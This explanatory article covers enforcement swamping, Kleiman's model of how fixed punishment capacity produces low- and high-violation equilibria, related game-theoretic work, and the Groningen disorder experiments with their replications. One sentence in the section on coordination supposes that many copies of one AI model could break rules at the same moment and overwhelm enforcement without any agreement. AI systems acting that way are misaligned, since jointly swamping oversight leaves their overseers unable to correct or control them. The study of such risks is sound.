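# Enforcement swamping: what happens when violators outnumber the capacity to punish

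## What enforcement swamping is

Enforcement swamping is the fall in each violator's risk of punishment when the number of violators grows but the capacity to punish them stays fixed. The lower risk makes violation more attractive to people who had been complying, so compliance can break down even when the rule, the penalty and the people stay the same. The idea comes from the study of crime, but it applies to any rule enforced by a limited staff, such as parking restrictions, tax law, water pollution limits or noise rules in an apartment building.

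Mark Kleiman, the American scholar of crime and drug policy who named enforcement swamping, explained it with a classroom example in an October 2009 blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. In a class of well-behaved children, Johnnie throws a spitball at Suzie. The teacher, Ms. Jones, can give him her full attention, and Johnnie and everyone watching learn that throwing spitballs isn't worth it. In an unruly class, Johnnie throws a spitball while Ms. Jones is breaking up a fight between Dick and Fred and six other children are acting up. Nobody rebukes Johnnie, and he learns that he can get away with almost anything.

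The two classes may contain the same children and teacher. A few accidents at the start of the period decide whether Ms. Jones gets the quiet class or the unruly one, and either pattern then sustains itself. Economists would call them a low-violation equilibrium and a high-violation equilibrium. A visitor who finds one room quiet and the next in uproar therefore cannot conclude that the second has worse children. Kleiman (1991) had already argued to criminologists in *Modelling Drug Markets* that if high and low offence rates can each sustain themselves, the cause of the difference may lie in the past, so a search through present conditions may miss it.

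### The deterrence condition

The reasoning starts from an old account of why threats work, one that runs from Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century to the economist Gary Becker in the twentieth. A person weighs what violating would bring against what it is likely to cost. Write *b* for the gain from violating (or the saving from not complying), *s* for what punishment would cost that person, and *p* for the sanction risk, the chance that a given violation leads to punishment. The person violates if

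*b* > *p* × *s*

Someone who gains $20 by violating and stands to lose $100 will violate whenever the risk of punishment is below one in five. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, stated this condition for a deliberately unrealistic offender who is perfectly rational, foresighted and self-controlled and has no scruples. He also assumed that punishment follows the offence soon enough that the delay doesn't matter.

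In its simplest form, this account treats *p* as something the authorities choose by putting more or less effort into catching people. Enforcement swamping adds the premise that *p* falls as the number of violators, *V*, rises. Let *K* be enforcement capacity, the number of violations the authorities can deal with in a period. If they pick among violators at random, *p* is 1 when *V* is at most *K*, and *K*/*V* when *V* is larger. Suppose Ms. Jones can deal with one child at a time. A child who throws a spitball alone is certain to be rebuked, but if seven children throw them, each has a one-in-seven chance. The rebuke then deters a child only if he minds it more than seven times as much as he enjoys throwing the spitball.

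This makes people's choices depend on one another, because each additional violator slightly lowers the risk of punishment for the rest. Kleiman often compared offenders to fish in a shoal. In the 1991 report he observed that the only drug dealer on a corner runs far more risk than one of twenty, because police routines spread officers over a city more evenly than dealers spread themselves. If that is right, offences should cluster by type, place and time. Drug markets do, although buyers' wish to find a seller quickly would also draw dealers to the same corner.

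Kleiman gave reasons to doubt that a harsher penalty can make up for a low risk of punishment. In theory it can, because *p* and *s* enter the condition as a product, so a sevenfold penalty offsets a one-in-seven risk. A city could impose a million dollars in parking fines more easily with a thousand tickets of $1,000 than with a hundred thousand tickets of $10. But a $1,000 ticket almost certainly hurts its recipient more than a hundred times as much as a $10 ticket. Worse, some people take gambles when they face losses, and a rare large fine deters them less than frequent small ones that add up to the same sum.

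### Detecting, proving and punishing

"Capacity" covers three jobs. Detecting a violation takes patrols, inspectors or auditors. Proving it takes investigators, lawyers and court time. Carrying out the punishment takes prison cells, probation officers or fine collectors. A violator is punished only when all three jobs are done, so the job with the least capacity sets *K*.

Suppose a city's inspectors can identify 900 illegal dumpers a month, its lawyers can prepare 120 cases and its collectors can bring in 400 fines. *K* is 120. If the city doubles the number of inspectors, *K* stays at 120 and the lawyers' backlog grows. Kleiman and Rebecca Young, in another chapter of the 1991 report, called the short input the limiting factor, as when a cook has butter, sugar and flour for two cakes but eggs for only one.

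The scarcest enforcement capacity varies by field. In wildlife and fisheries protection, it is often the capacity to detect offences. The review *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* lists difficulty detecting offences and short resources among the obstacles to securing compliance. In drug enforcement, Kleiman thought court time and prison space could be the limit, more than police agents' hours, and he pointed to New York City's cocaine cases in the 1980s.

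The distinction matters because the spread of violations affects the three jobs differently. Detection gets easier. An agent finds a dealer sooner in a busy drug market than in a quiet one, and the crowd of real buyers gives cover to undercover police. Trials don't get faster, since the hundredth takes about as long as the first. Capacity is therefore most nearly fixed where proof or punishment is the scarce step. Kleiman took an interest in tactics that may avoid this bottleneck because they need no arrest or trial, such as noting the licence numbers of cars cruising for drugs and sending postcards to their owners.

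### From overload to swamping

The idea of enforcement swamping is older than the term. In the 1970s, criminologists debated why the chance and length of punishment tended to be low where crime was high. Many saw this as evidence that punishment deters crime. The "overload" argument reversed the causation, holding that heavy crime exhausts the police, courts and prisons and so lowers the punishment per offence. *Deterrence, Overload, and Incapacitation* (Geerken and Gove, 1977) compared these two explanations with a third, that crime falls because offenders are behind bars. *Crime rates, sanction levels, and constraints on prison population*, an article in the *Law & Society Review*, found that the pattern for imprisonment was more consistent with crime rates lowering sanctions than with the reverse.

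That finding supports the first half of enforcement swamping, that more violations lower the risk of punishment, but it complicates the evidence for the second half, that a lower risk leads to more violations. A single correlation between crime and punishment cannot be evidence for both. Kleiman conceded in 1991 that the ratio of punishments to offences already contains the offence rate, so anyone who uses the ratio to explain that rate puts it on both sides of the equation. Evidence for the second half has to come from cases where the capacity to punish changed for reasons unrelated to the offence rate.

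Writers on riots had reached much the same idea. Many people would not break into a shop and steal at a burglar's usual risk of being caught, but some of them will once a crowd is doing it, because a limited number of police must divide their attention among the crowd. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, treated "enforcement swamping" and "overload theory" as two names for the same idea, which they described as well known in the literatures on deterrence and urban riots.

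Kleiman developed his own version over almost twenty years. The 1991 report, written for the research arm of the US Justice Department, presents the full model in a chapter on parking. A 1993 paper, *Enforcement Swamping*, introduced the name. The 2005 report and a 2009 book share the title *When Brute Force Fails*, and the book's fourth chapter adapts his paper with Beau Kilmer. The "brute force" was American imprisonment, which had grown from about 300,000 people in the mid-1970s to more than two million, with a fall in crime that Kleiman thought hardly proportionate. He wanted to know whether a country could have less crime and less punishment at once. If risk depends on the number of violators, it might, because an enforcer who reduces that number can make punishment nearly certain and then seldom need to impose it.

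### What the idea assumes

The feedback requires people to respond to risk, though they need not be perfectly rational. Kleiman assumed only that potential offenders are, on average, somewhat less likely to offend when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. But many people respond to other things. The review *A Network Approach to Compliance* reports that people obey more when they regard the rules and the authorities as legitimate, and that some feel bound to obey the law as such, even where enforcement is weak. Among such people, a burst of violations from some other cause would still lower each violator's risk of punishment, but the lower risk would not lead to more violations, because they were not obeying out of fear of punishment.

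People at the other extreme violate at almost any risk. They do not respond to dilution either, but they use up enforcement capacity, and Kleiman thought that a fairly small number of them could help tip everyone else into widespread violation. If the gain from violating exceeds the sanction, even guaranteed punishment will not deter people who weigh only the two. More inspectors will not help in that case, because the penalty is too small.

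People must also perceive the risk roughly as it is. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, argues that behaviour follows the likelihood of punishment that people perceive. The review *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* distinguishes the actual chance of detection from the driver's estimate of it, and judges the estimate more likely to affect driving. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, also a review, likewise defines deterrence by the costs and benefits that the offender perceives. Geerken and Gove, in *Deterrence*, proposed treating deterrence as a mechanism for transmitting information rather than simply as a system of sanctions.

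When people misjudge the risk of punishment, the feedback stalls or arrives late. If the risk fell from certainty to one in seven last week, their behavior will not change until they hear of it. The same lag works against an enforcer who adds staff. Kleiman warned that offenders may not notice even a substantial change on their own, and that a policy that looks disastrous at first may succeed if the authorities persist. If most people overestimate the risk, they keep complying with a rule that the authorities could not enforce against widespread violation.

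The remaining assumption is that capacity does not grow with violations. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) assumes that the authorities choose their enforcement resources in advance and cannot increase them afterwards, which leads to multiple equilibria. Kleiman called fixed capacity a limiting case. In practice, agents go where the offenders are, voters demand action, and budgets rise. If *K* grows in proportion to *V*, each violator's risk stays the same and there is no swamping. If *K* grows more slowly, the feedback is weaker but still present. For example, if violations triple while capacity doubles, each violator's risk falls by a third.

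This in-between case is confusing from the outside. Arrests, seizures and convictions all rise, but the market keeps growing, so enforcement appears to achieve nothing. Kleiman thought it "not far-fetched" to see American cocaine this way in the late 1970s and 1980s, when prices collapsed and consumption grew rapidly. That is a fair reading, but anything else that made cocaine cheaper to supply would also have lowered prices and raised sales.

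For some offences, automation can break the assumption that enforcement capacity stays fixed as violations increase. A red light camera works without a human operator and records the seventh driver as readily as the first, so detection at that junction rises with the number of violations, though the capacity to process those violations may not.

The formula *K*/*V* also assumes that enforcers choose among violators at random, or at least give each about the same chance of punishment. Enforcers can instead use dynamic concentration, which means bringing one group under control before turning to the next.

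### Three ways to outnumber the enforcers

Violations can come to exceed capacity through imitation as well as through diluted risk. Someone whose friends are enthusiastic about a drug may start using it without considering the police. In his list of reasons why drug markets persist, Kleiman separated the spreading of enforcement over more transactions from the initiation of friends by recent users. In both cases, violations lead to more violations. But if capacity grew exactly in step with violations, the risk would stay constant and growth by dilution would stop, while growth by imitation could continue because it doesn't depend on the risk.

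Violations can also exceed enforcement capacity without feedback, when many people with the same disposition face the same situation at once. On the first hot Saturday of a ban on garden hoses, a thousand householders may water their lawns without checking what their neighbours are doing. With only two inspectors in the town, each householder's risk of punishment is tiny from the start, but none of them needs to know that to break the ban.

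Kleiman's parking example includes a similar case. Drivers who have settled into obeying could still swamp the lone ticket-writer if they all agreed to park illegally on the same day. He set the danger aside because offenders seldom coordinate openly. Without an agreement, the drivers would test the system one at a time, and it would hold. But offenders with a shared disposition can break the rules at the same time without agreeing to, which is why copies of a single AI model, all running on the same trained weights, are a natural case to examine.

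A burst of this kind can also set off the other two processes. If people hear on Monday that a thousand others watered their lawns and hardly anyone was fined, some of those who let their grass go brown will learn how small the risk of a fine was, and others will notice only that their neighbours' lawns are green.

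## How limited capacity creates two stable levels of violation

Suppose a town has 100 people, each of whom would gain 10 by breaking a rule. Each violator who is punished loses 15, and the authorities can punish at most ten violators a month, chosen at random. A person breaks the rule if the risk of punishment, *p*, is below two in three, because the expected loss of 15*p* is then less than the gain of 10.

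With 12 violators, the risk is ten in twelve. The expected cost of violating is 12.5, so each of the 12 would do better to stop. With 20 violators, the risk is one in two and the expected cost is 7.5, so people who had been complying would do better to join in. The balance lies where the expected cost equals the gain:

*b* = *s* × *K*/*V*, or *V* = *sK*/*b* = 15 × 10/10 = 15

Fifteen is the tipping point. Above it violation grows by itself, and below it violation shrinks.

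Only two levels of violation are stable in this town. If nobody violates the rule, a lone violator would be certain to face a penalty of 15 for a gain of 10, so nobody starts. If everybody violates it, each person has a one in ten chance of being punished. The expected penalty is then 1.5, and anyone who went back to obeying would give up a net gain of 8.5.

A town where everyone complies needs little enforcement capacity to stay that way. Even a capacity of one would make punishment certain for a lone violator, although two friends who acted together would each face a one-in-two risk and gain on average. The other nine units provide a margin of safety, so the town will recover even if as many as 14 people violate by mistake or out of bravado.

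Ending universal violation by capacity alone is much harder, because the tipping point has to rise above 100, which takes a capacity of 67. At 66 the expected cost is 9.9, just less than the gain, so everybody keeps violating. Raising capacity from 10 to anything up to 66 punishes more people but deters nobody. A council that doubled its enforcement budget and saw no change might reasonably but wrongly conclude that punishment doesn't work on its residents. A harsher penalty could also end universal violation, but with a capacity of 10 it would have to exceed 100 instead of 15.

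### When people differ

Real people gain different amounts from breaking a rule and do not all switch at once. Suppose their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 20, so that five of the 100 people fall within each unit of gain. The sanction is still 15, and capacity is now 30.

At a given risk *p*, everyone whose gain exceeds 15*p* violates, which is 5 × (20 − 15*p*) = 100 − 75*p* people. A level of violation can last only if the risk it produces leads that same number of people to violate.

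If there are 30 violators or fewer, the authorities can punish them all, and *p* is 1. Then 25 people violate, the ones who gain more than 15 and will accept certain punishment. Since 25 is within capacity, this level sustains itself. If there are more than 30 violators, *p* is 30/*V*, and the number has to satisfy

*V* = 100 − 75 × 30/*V*, or *V*² − 100*V* + 2,250 = 0

The two solutions are about 34 and 66 violators. The smaller is the tipping point, because one extra violator there lowers the risk of punishment enough to draw in nearly two others, who draw in more. At 66, an extra violator draws in only about half a person on average, so the number of violators falls back to about 66.

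The town therefore has a low-violation equilibrium, in which 25 people violate and the authorities punish all of them. It also has a high-violation equilibrium, in which 66 people violate and the authorities punish 30, so there is more punishment as well as more violation. The same 25 people violate in both equilibria, and about 34 people, whose gains are small, comply in both. The remaining 41 violate only in the high-violation equilibrium.

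How much room there is for both outcomes depends on capacity.

| Capacity | Low-violation equilibrium | Tipping point | High-violation equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | none | none | 76 |
| 26 | 25 | 27 | 73 |
| 30 | 25 | 34 | 66 |
| 33 | 25 | 45 | 55 |
| 34 | 25 | none | none |

Below a capacity of 25, the authorities cannot punish even all the people who would violate at any risk, and the low-violation equilibrium disappears. Above about 33.3, the equation has no solution, and the high-violation equilibrium disappears. At a capacity of 26, the low-violation equilibrium has 25 violators and 25 punishments, just as it does at 33, but two more violators would be enough to move the town to the high-violation equilibrium.

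Dilution does not guarantee two equilibria. If the gains ran from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 20, the risk would still fall as the number of violators grew, but the town would have a single equilibrium at every level of capacity. Because people's gains would be more spread out, fewer people would be close to violating, and each fall in risk would lead too few more of them to violate to keep violation rising.

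Feedback matters even where there is only one equilibrium, because it amplifies any other change. Near the high-violation equilibrium, if ten people begin to violate for reasons of their own, roughly ten more follow because the risk has fallen. Tabarrok (1997), in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, gives an example in which a person whose inclination to crime increases commits nearly twice as many extra crimes as a standard model implies. The example illustrates a strong case, since it assumes feedback close to the level at which the equilibrium might become unstable. His warning to forecasters also applies when feedback is weaker. Anyone who predicts crime from the number of young men in the population, and assumes that arrest and imprisonment rates will stay on their past course, will predict too small a rise when that number grows and too small a fall when it shrinks.

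### Lasting effects of temporary changes

Suppose the town is stuck at 66 violators and borrows enough staff to raise its capacity *K* from 30 to 40, and that people respond each month to the risk they saw the month before. The number of violators falls to 54 after one month, 45 after two and 33 after three. Since 33 is below the tipping point for a capacity of 30, the borrowed staff can then leave, and the number will keep falling to 25 and stay there. If they leave after two months instead, it climbs back to 66.

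The three-month surge requires 30 extra punishments. Once the town has settled, it imposes five fewer punishments a month than before the surge, which offsets the extra 30 in six months.

A temporary cut in capacity can have the opposite effect, and faster. If the orderly town loses ten units of capacity for a single month, the authorities punish only 20 of its 25 violators. The risk of punishment falls to four in five, and the next month, all 40 people who gain more than 12 from a violation commit one. Restoring the old capacity then won't bring violations back down, because 40 is above the tipping point of 34. The town moves to the high-violation equilibrium and will need a surge to return.

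Tabarrok used this reasoning to defend the governor of Indiana, who had sent state troopers into the city of Gary to control crime. Critics objected that the troopers could not stay permanently. Tabarrok answered that this matters only if high crime is the city's only equilibrium, since otherwise crime might settle at a lower level after they left. He offered this as a possibility and gave no figures for what happened in Gary. His other example was graffiti on the New York subway. Cleaning a few cars at a time failed because vandals promptly painted them again, but cleaning nearly all of them quickly had a more lasting effect. This example supports a large push over a gradual one, but it is weaker evidence about punishment, because cleaning the trains also meant that fewer people saw the graffiti.

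### Which equilibrium people settle on

When both levels are possible, the model alone does not determine which will occur. Tabarrok thought that people might react to an outside event, even one with no rational connection to the risk, so a minor event could set off a large rise in crime. In *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, Baker and Miceli (2024) treat the problem as one of credibility. A threat to punish deters only if the enforcer can carry it out, and a limited budget makes that doubtful when crime is high. They compare several rules that game theorists use to predict which equilibrium people will choose.

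One of these, payoff dominance, picks the outcome that the players prefer. In the town of identical people, that outcome is universal violation, which gives each person a net 8.5, while compliance gives nothing. Potential offenders in Bond and Hagerty's model likewise prefer the high-crime equilibrium. That preference reflects only the offenders' interests, not those of the people harmed by the crimes.

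Risk dominance instead selects the choice that is safer for someone unsure what the others will do. The global games approach models this uncertainty by giving each person slightly different information, for example about the size of the police force. In standard cases, the person on the margin then behaves as if every possible number of other violators were equally likely. With 100 identical people and a capacity of ten, the average risk of punishment under that belief is about one in three and the expected penalty is 4.9. Since the gain is 10, they violate. Compliance becomes the predicted outcome only when capacity reaches 31. That is far more than is needed to sustain compliance once it exists, but less than half the 67 needed to rule out universal violation.

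These rules suit people who face a choice for the first time. Residents who have lived for years in an orderly town can better predict what their neighbours will do, and they will probably keep complying.

### Why more resources can worsen crime

In the town, extra capacity sometimes fails to reduce violation, but it never increases it. Bond and Hagerty found that extra capacity can do harm when people choose both whether to offend and how serious an offence to commit.

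The basic model has two potential offenders and one investigator. Each offender can commit no crime, a moderate crime or a severe one. The investigator sees only an imperfect clue about each and investigates the one who looks worse. Suppose the maximum penalty is 10. If both commit severe crimes, each has an even chance of being investigated and an expected penalty of 5. If only one does, the clues might point to him eight times in ten, so his expected penalty is 8. When a severe crime is worth between 5 and 8 to each offender, they may both commit it or both abstain.

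Bond and Hagerty used this model to ask whether moderate crime should also carry the maximum penalty. Suppose two people can each gain 5.2 from severe crime or 2.6 from moderate crime, and both are committing severe crimes, for a net gain of 0.2 each. If one switches to moderate crime, he looks less suspicious than the other and faces perhaps a 35% chance of investigation. With the maximum penalty of 10, his expected penalty is 3.5, so he would lose by switching. If the penalty for moderate crime is 6, his expected penalty is 2.1 and his net gain is 0.5, so he switches. But if both commit moderate crimes, they look equally suspicious, and each faces an expected penalty of 3 for a gain of 2.6, so they are better off committing no crime. The lighter penalty therefore ends the crime wave, even though neither person ends up committing moderate crime. In a population that is already law-abiding,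 the same reduction may only make moderate crime more tempting.

The harmful effect of extra capacity also depends on the difference in risk between moderate and severe crime. Suppose one investigator covers 100 moderate offenders. Each has a one-in-100 chance of being investigated, but if the clues are accurate, a person who turns to severe crime stands out and is almost certain to be investigated. If the investigator covers only two people, a moderate offender already faces an even chance of investigation, so turning to severe crime adds much less risk. The extra capacity per person raises the risk of moderate crime more than the risk of severe crime, so some people who would have stopped at moderate crime will go further.

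Bond and Hagerty proved this for a case with accurate clues, a limited penalty for moderate crime and people who settle on the lowest-crime equilibrium available. The same increase in capacity also makes a crime-free outcome more likely, so the overall effect is mixed. In that case, better information lowers crime without this drawback. They saw a parallel with community policing, which moves officers from patrol cars to foot patrols. The officers reach fewer emergencies quickly but learn more from residents about whom to investigate.

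### When more crime raises the risk

The analysis so far assumes that more violations lower the chance of punishment. Bar-Gill and Harel (2001), in *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, argue that a higher crime rate can raise or lower the expected sanction, by varying amounts. If it raises the expected sanction, an increase in crime tends to deter further crime, and the high-violation equilibrium may not exist.

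There are good reasons to expect this in some fields. A wave of similar burglaries gives detectives more evidence to compare than a single burglary, and one arrested burglar may name others. Alarm makes victims more willing to report and witnesses more willing to testify. Voters who put up with occasional theft may demand a larger police force when theft becomes common. An agency with hundreds of similar cases can also develop a routine that reduces the work each one takes.

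Game theorists who study inspection have long used models in which enforcement responds like this. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the simplest one. A person chooses whether to violate while an inspector chooses whether to inspect. A person who violates gains 2 if the inspector stays away and loses 1 if the inspector comes. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one, and loses 1 by inspecting someone who has complied. Neither can settle on a fixed choice, because the other would exploit it. In the only equilibrium, the person violates a quarter of the time and the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time. If violation becomes more common than that, the inspector does better by inspecting, so the risk of being caught rises and violation falls back.

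In this game, a harsher penalty reduces how often the inspector inspects but not how often the person violates. If the violator loses 4 instead of 1 when caught, the inspector needs to inspect only a third of the time, and the person still violates a quarter of the time. In the town, a harsher penalty raises the tipping point. The effects differ because the inspector can always inspect more when it is worthwhile, while the town's authorities are already doing all they can.

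Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, model the game in populations of limited size, where people copy others who are doing better. Eventually, by chance, either everyone commits crime or no one does. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime usually disappeared when penalties were high or barely above the gain from crime. Penalties in between were more likely to end with everyone committing crime. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the outcome depended on the initial level of crime, but in the opposite direction from enforcement swamping. If crime was rare at the start, inspectors caught little and stopped inspecting, and everyone turned to crime. Crime died out if it was common at the start, because inspecting was then worthwhile.

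This is consistent with the town model because the two models treat scarcity differently. Ishikawa and Fontanari pair each citizen with an inspector for every encounter, however few inspectors there are, so the risk depends on the share of inspectors who choose to inspect. A small inspectorate in their model changes its habits quickly but never runs out of time. Their result describes an agency that inspects less when there is little to find, such as a tax office that closes its fraud unit after a few quiet years.

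The effect of dilution thus depends on how much capacity grows with violations. The risk of punishment falls whenever capacity grows more slowly than violations, but a high-violation equilibrium requires capacity to grow more slowly still. In the town with varied gains and a capacity of 30, if every five violations beyond 30 bring one extra unit of capacity, the high-violation equilibrium survives, but at 45 violators instead of 66. If every four bring an extra unit, it disappears, even though the risk still falls as violations rise. A fairly modest response from the authorities is therefore enough to leave the town with one equilibrium.

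The response also has to come in time. Bond and Hagerty point out that tax offices, regulators and police forces depend on trained people whom they cannot hire at short notice. Tabarrok similarly answered the point about budgets by saying that the public seems slow to react to rising crime. This answer only partly succeeds, because if budgets catch up after five years, the town has a five-year crime wave but not a lasting high-crime equilibrium. Dilution is most likely in a riot, which ends before anyone can hire, or where some step, such as trials, stays scarce however much the authorities spend.

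### Why two equilibria are hard to prove

Suppose a researcher finds one town with 25 violators, all punished, and another with 66 violators, of whom the authorities punish 30. The towns could be alike but in different equilibria, or 66 people in the second town could gain more than 15 from violating and so would do it even if punishment were certain. Crime statistics would be the same in both cases because they don't include what people gain from violating. They don't show the tipping point either, since no town stays there for long.

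The statistics are also less reliable for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug dealing, because when capacity falls, police record fewer offences even if the true number is rising. Data on offences that victims report are less affected, though victims who expect nothing to happen may not report them.

A temporary change in enforcement capacity would distinguish the two explanations, provided the change was not a response to crime itself. A police strike, for example, could provide such a change. After a surge in enforcement ends, violations should stay low if the town had two equilibria and rise again if its people simply gain more from violating. Even then, violations could stay low because people who obeyed for three months formed a habit, or because the most active offenders are still in prison.

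A sudden jump in crime doesn't prove that the capacity to punish is limited. *Crime and punishment* (Gordon, Iglesias and colleagues, 2007) simulated 1,000 people over 240 months and gave each an honesty score. Every punished theft raised everyone's score except the thief's, and every unpunished theft lowered everyone's score, the thief's most of all. The chance of punishment rose with the amount stolen, up to a maximum. With a 30% chance for the smallest thefts and a maximum of 50%, everyone's honesty fell to zero. When the maximum was 60%, most people became or stayed highly honest and crime remained limited. Gordon and colleagues expected that a society with high crime would need a much higher chance of punishment to recover than it would have needed to keep crime low in the first place.

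This looks much like the town, since the change is abrupt and harder to reverse than to start. But the chance of punishment in these simulations does not depend on how many people steal, so dilution plays no part. The change comes from the rule for honesty, under which honesty rises on average when more than half of crimes are punished and falls when fewer are. The simulations also make recovery harder by assumption, since anyone whose honesty reaches zero stays there permanently.

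Researchers can hold the gains and the capacity fixed in a laboratory. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, modelled a government that can audit only a fraction of the people who owe it tax. Each person can settle in advance for a set price or refuse and risk an audit, which would collect the full debt. Auditors choose at random among those who refuse. If each person owes 100, the price is 60 and the government can audit a tenth of the people, someone who refuses alone is certain to be audited and pay 100. If everyone refuses, each expects to pay 10. The theory therefore allows two outcomes, one in which everyone settles and one in which no one does.

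When Chassang and colleagues ran a version of this game as an experiment, players facing random audits did not systematically end up at the low-settlement equilibrium. This is consistent with the theory, which permits either outcome, but it shows that a group evidently can fail to refuse en masse even when doing so would overwhelm the auditors. The experiment also found that players reasoned less well than the theory assumes. A player who hasn't worked out how little risk there is in refusing when many others refuse has less reason to join them.

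## How visible violations encourage more violations

People judge a rule partly from what they see others do. The simplest models of enforcement swamping leave this out, assuming that people know how many others are violating and care about that number only because it affects their own risk. Suppose a driver finds eight cars parked illegally on a stretch of kerb, none with a ticket. She may conclude that ticket-writers seldom come, and also that her neighbours don't think the rule matters, so nobody will think better of her for obeying it.

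The two conclusions need different remedies. A driver who thinks ticket-writers never come will change her mind once she sees a few tickets, but one who thinks nobody respects the rule may keep parking illegally until other people stop.

A researcher could use parking tickets to separate the influence of other violators from the risk of punishment. She would leave one street clear, put illegally parked cars on another, and put illegally parked cars with tickets on a third. If drivers respond only to risk, the ticketed cars should deter them at least as well as the clear street does. If more drivers park illegally beside the ticketed cars than on the clear street, they are probably following the example of others.

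Another method is to remove the threat of punishment altogether. In *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015) asked 466 participants to throw a die and paid them according to the number they reported. Some participants learned about other people's lies before a later throw, and they went on to lie more than a control group that received no such information.

Nobody risked punishment, so a lower estimate of the risk cannot explain the difference. The information may have alerted a few players to an opportunity they had overlooked, but people probably felt less bound to be honest once they knew that others were not. Field experiments can test how strong this influence is on the street, where people also have to consider the police.

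### The Groningen experiments

*The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports the best-known field experiments, which tested whether seeing signs that others have broken one rule leads people to break a different one. In the Dutch city of Groningen, the researchers planted evidence that a rule had been broken and watched from a hidden position to see whether passers-by broke another. They then compared the results with those from the same place when it was in good order.

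In one experiment, researchers attached flyers to the handlebars of bicycles that shoppers had parked in an alley, beside a sign prohibiting graffiti. The alley had no bins, so the owners had to take the flyer with them or litter. When the walls were clean, 33% of owners dropped the flyer or hung it on someone else's bicycle, compared with 69% when graffiti covered the walls.

| Sign that others had broken a rule | Violation observed | Orderly setting | Disorderly setting |
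|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign prohibiting it | Littering | 33% of 77 | 69% of 77 |
| Bicycles locked to a fence against a police notice | Using a closed entrance | 27% of 44 | 82% of 49 |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Littering | 30% of 60 | 58% of 60 |
| Sound of illegal firecrackers | Littering | 52% of 50 | 80% of 46 |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing €5 | 13% of 71 | 27% of 60 |
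| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing €5 | 13% of 71 | 25% of 72 |

At the fence, the closed entrance still had a gap about 50 centimetres wide, and obeying the notice meant a 200-metre detour. In the car park, the researchers smeared the trolley handles with petroleum jelly so that shoppers wouldn't use the trolleys and clear them away. An envelope stuck out of the mailbox, with a €5 note visible through its address window.

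Keizer and colleagues explained the results as a conflict between goals. People want to act appropriately, but they also want to avoid effort and to gain money. When they see that others have ignored a rule, their wish to act appropriately weakens and they act on the other goals instead. Seeing one rule broken can therefore lead people to break a different one. Someone who would never spray a wall may drop a flyer because another person sprayed it.

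Keizer and colleagues argued that guesses about law enforcement could not explain the results. The Groningen police generally tolerated littering, so a clean wall gave nobody reason to fear a fine for dropping a flyer, and people would not infer from litter that the police ignore theft. This argument is convincing about the police, but a dirty mailbox may also suggest that residents don't watch the street closely and won't challenge a stranger who takes an envelope. The Groningen experiments show that one kind of violation can lead to another, but they do not separate the effect of disrespect for rules from that of a lower fear of rebuke.

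### Criticism and replications

*Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) lists several reasons to doubt the Groningen results. Other conditions may have differed between the orderly and disorderly periods. The observers had no scoring protocol, so their expectations could have affected what they recorded, and nobody established that two observers would agree on what they saw. Repeated testing made false positives more likely, and so would any influence participants had on one another. At the fence, for example, people who saw someone step through the gap may have copied them.

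The theft results look the weakest. The percentages imply 9 thefts at the clean mailbox, 16 at the one with graffiti and 18 at the one with litter, and both comparisons use the same 71 people at the clean mailbox. For the litter comparison, Keizer and colleagues reported a 4.7% probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. The usual two-sided test gives about 6%, just above the conventional 5% limit. The differences in littering and trespassing are much too large for this objection to apply, although biased observation could still have inflated them.

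Keuschnigg and Wolbring repeated the littering and theft experiments in Munich and added one on jaywalking (*Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, 2015). At two student dormitories, 35% of cyclists littered a flyer when the parking area was clean, compared with 54% when the researchers had strewn rubbish bags, bottles and boxes around the area. At pedestrian lights, 18% of people who saw nobody else cross on red did so themselves, compared with 45% of those who saw someone cross. When an envelope of money lay in front of a clean mailbox, 13% of passers-by stole it and 19% posted it. When two wrecked bicycles were nearby, 20% stole it and 12% posted it.

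These results resemble the Dutch ones and share some of their problems. The dormitories were clean in the first week and dirty in the second, so students may have littered more because they were tired of finding flyers on their bicycles. At the lights, only 29 people saw someone else cross on red, and anyone who sees another person reach the far side also learns that the road is safe.

Keuschnigg and Wolbring preferred an explanation based on risk. It isn't worth anyone's time to look up the true chance of being rebuked or fined for littering, so people judge it from what they see around them. If nobody has cleaned up the mess or stopped those who made it, a rebuke seems unlikely. One more wrapper on a dirty pavement also does little harm, so any rebuke is likely to be mild.

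They predicted that such clues would matter less when more was at stake, and tested this by varying the money in the envelope. With €5, the theft rate rose from 10% in the clean setting to 21% beside the wrecked bicycles. With €10, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. With €100, the bicycles made no difference. Perhaps people tempted by €100 think about the real danger instead of relying on the look of the street. Each rate comes from only 90 people, but the results suggest that visible disorder has the most influence on petty violations.

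Keuschnigg and Wolbring also expected disorder to have more effect in close-knit places, where people normally count on neighbours to intervene and a mess comes as a surprise. Rubbish raised littering by 24 percentage points at the close-knit dormitory and by 16 at the other, but with about 40 students in each group, chance could easily produce that gap. Theft showed the opposite pattern, with a larger effect in the less close-knit district.

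*Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker 2017) covers 12,528 people in 84 field experiments across 33 neighbourhoods, so small samples are less of a problem. The effect of disorder was smaller than the original experiments suggested and varied with the person and the neighbourhood, so we can't assume that graffiti doubles littering everywhere. A modest effect can still matter in a town close to its tipping point.

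### From disorder to serious crime

The Groningen researchers were testing the broken-windows theory, which the political scientist James Q. Wilson and the criminologist George Kelling set out in the *Atlantic* in 1982. The theory takes its name from their claim, quoted in the Minneapolis Star Tribune, that if a broken window "is left unrepaired, all the rest of the windows will soon be broken." As evidence they cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo parked a car with its hood up and no licence plate in a poor part of New York.

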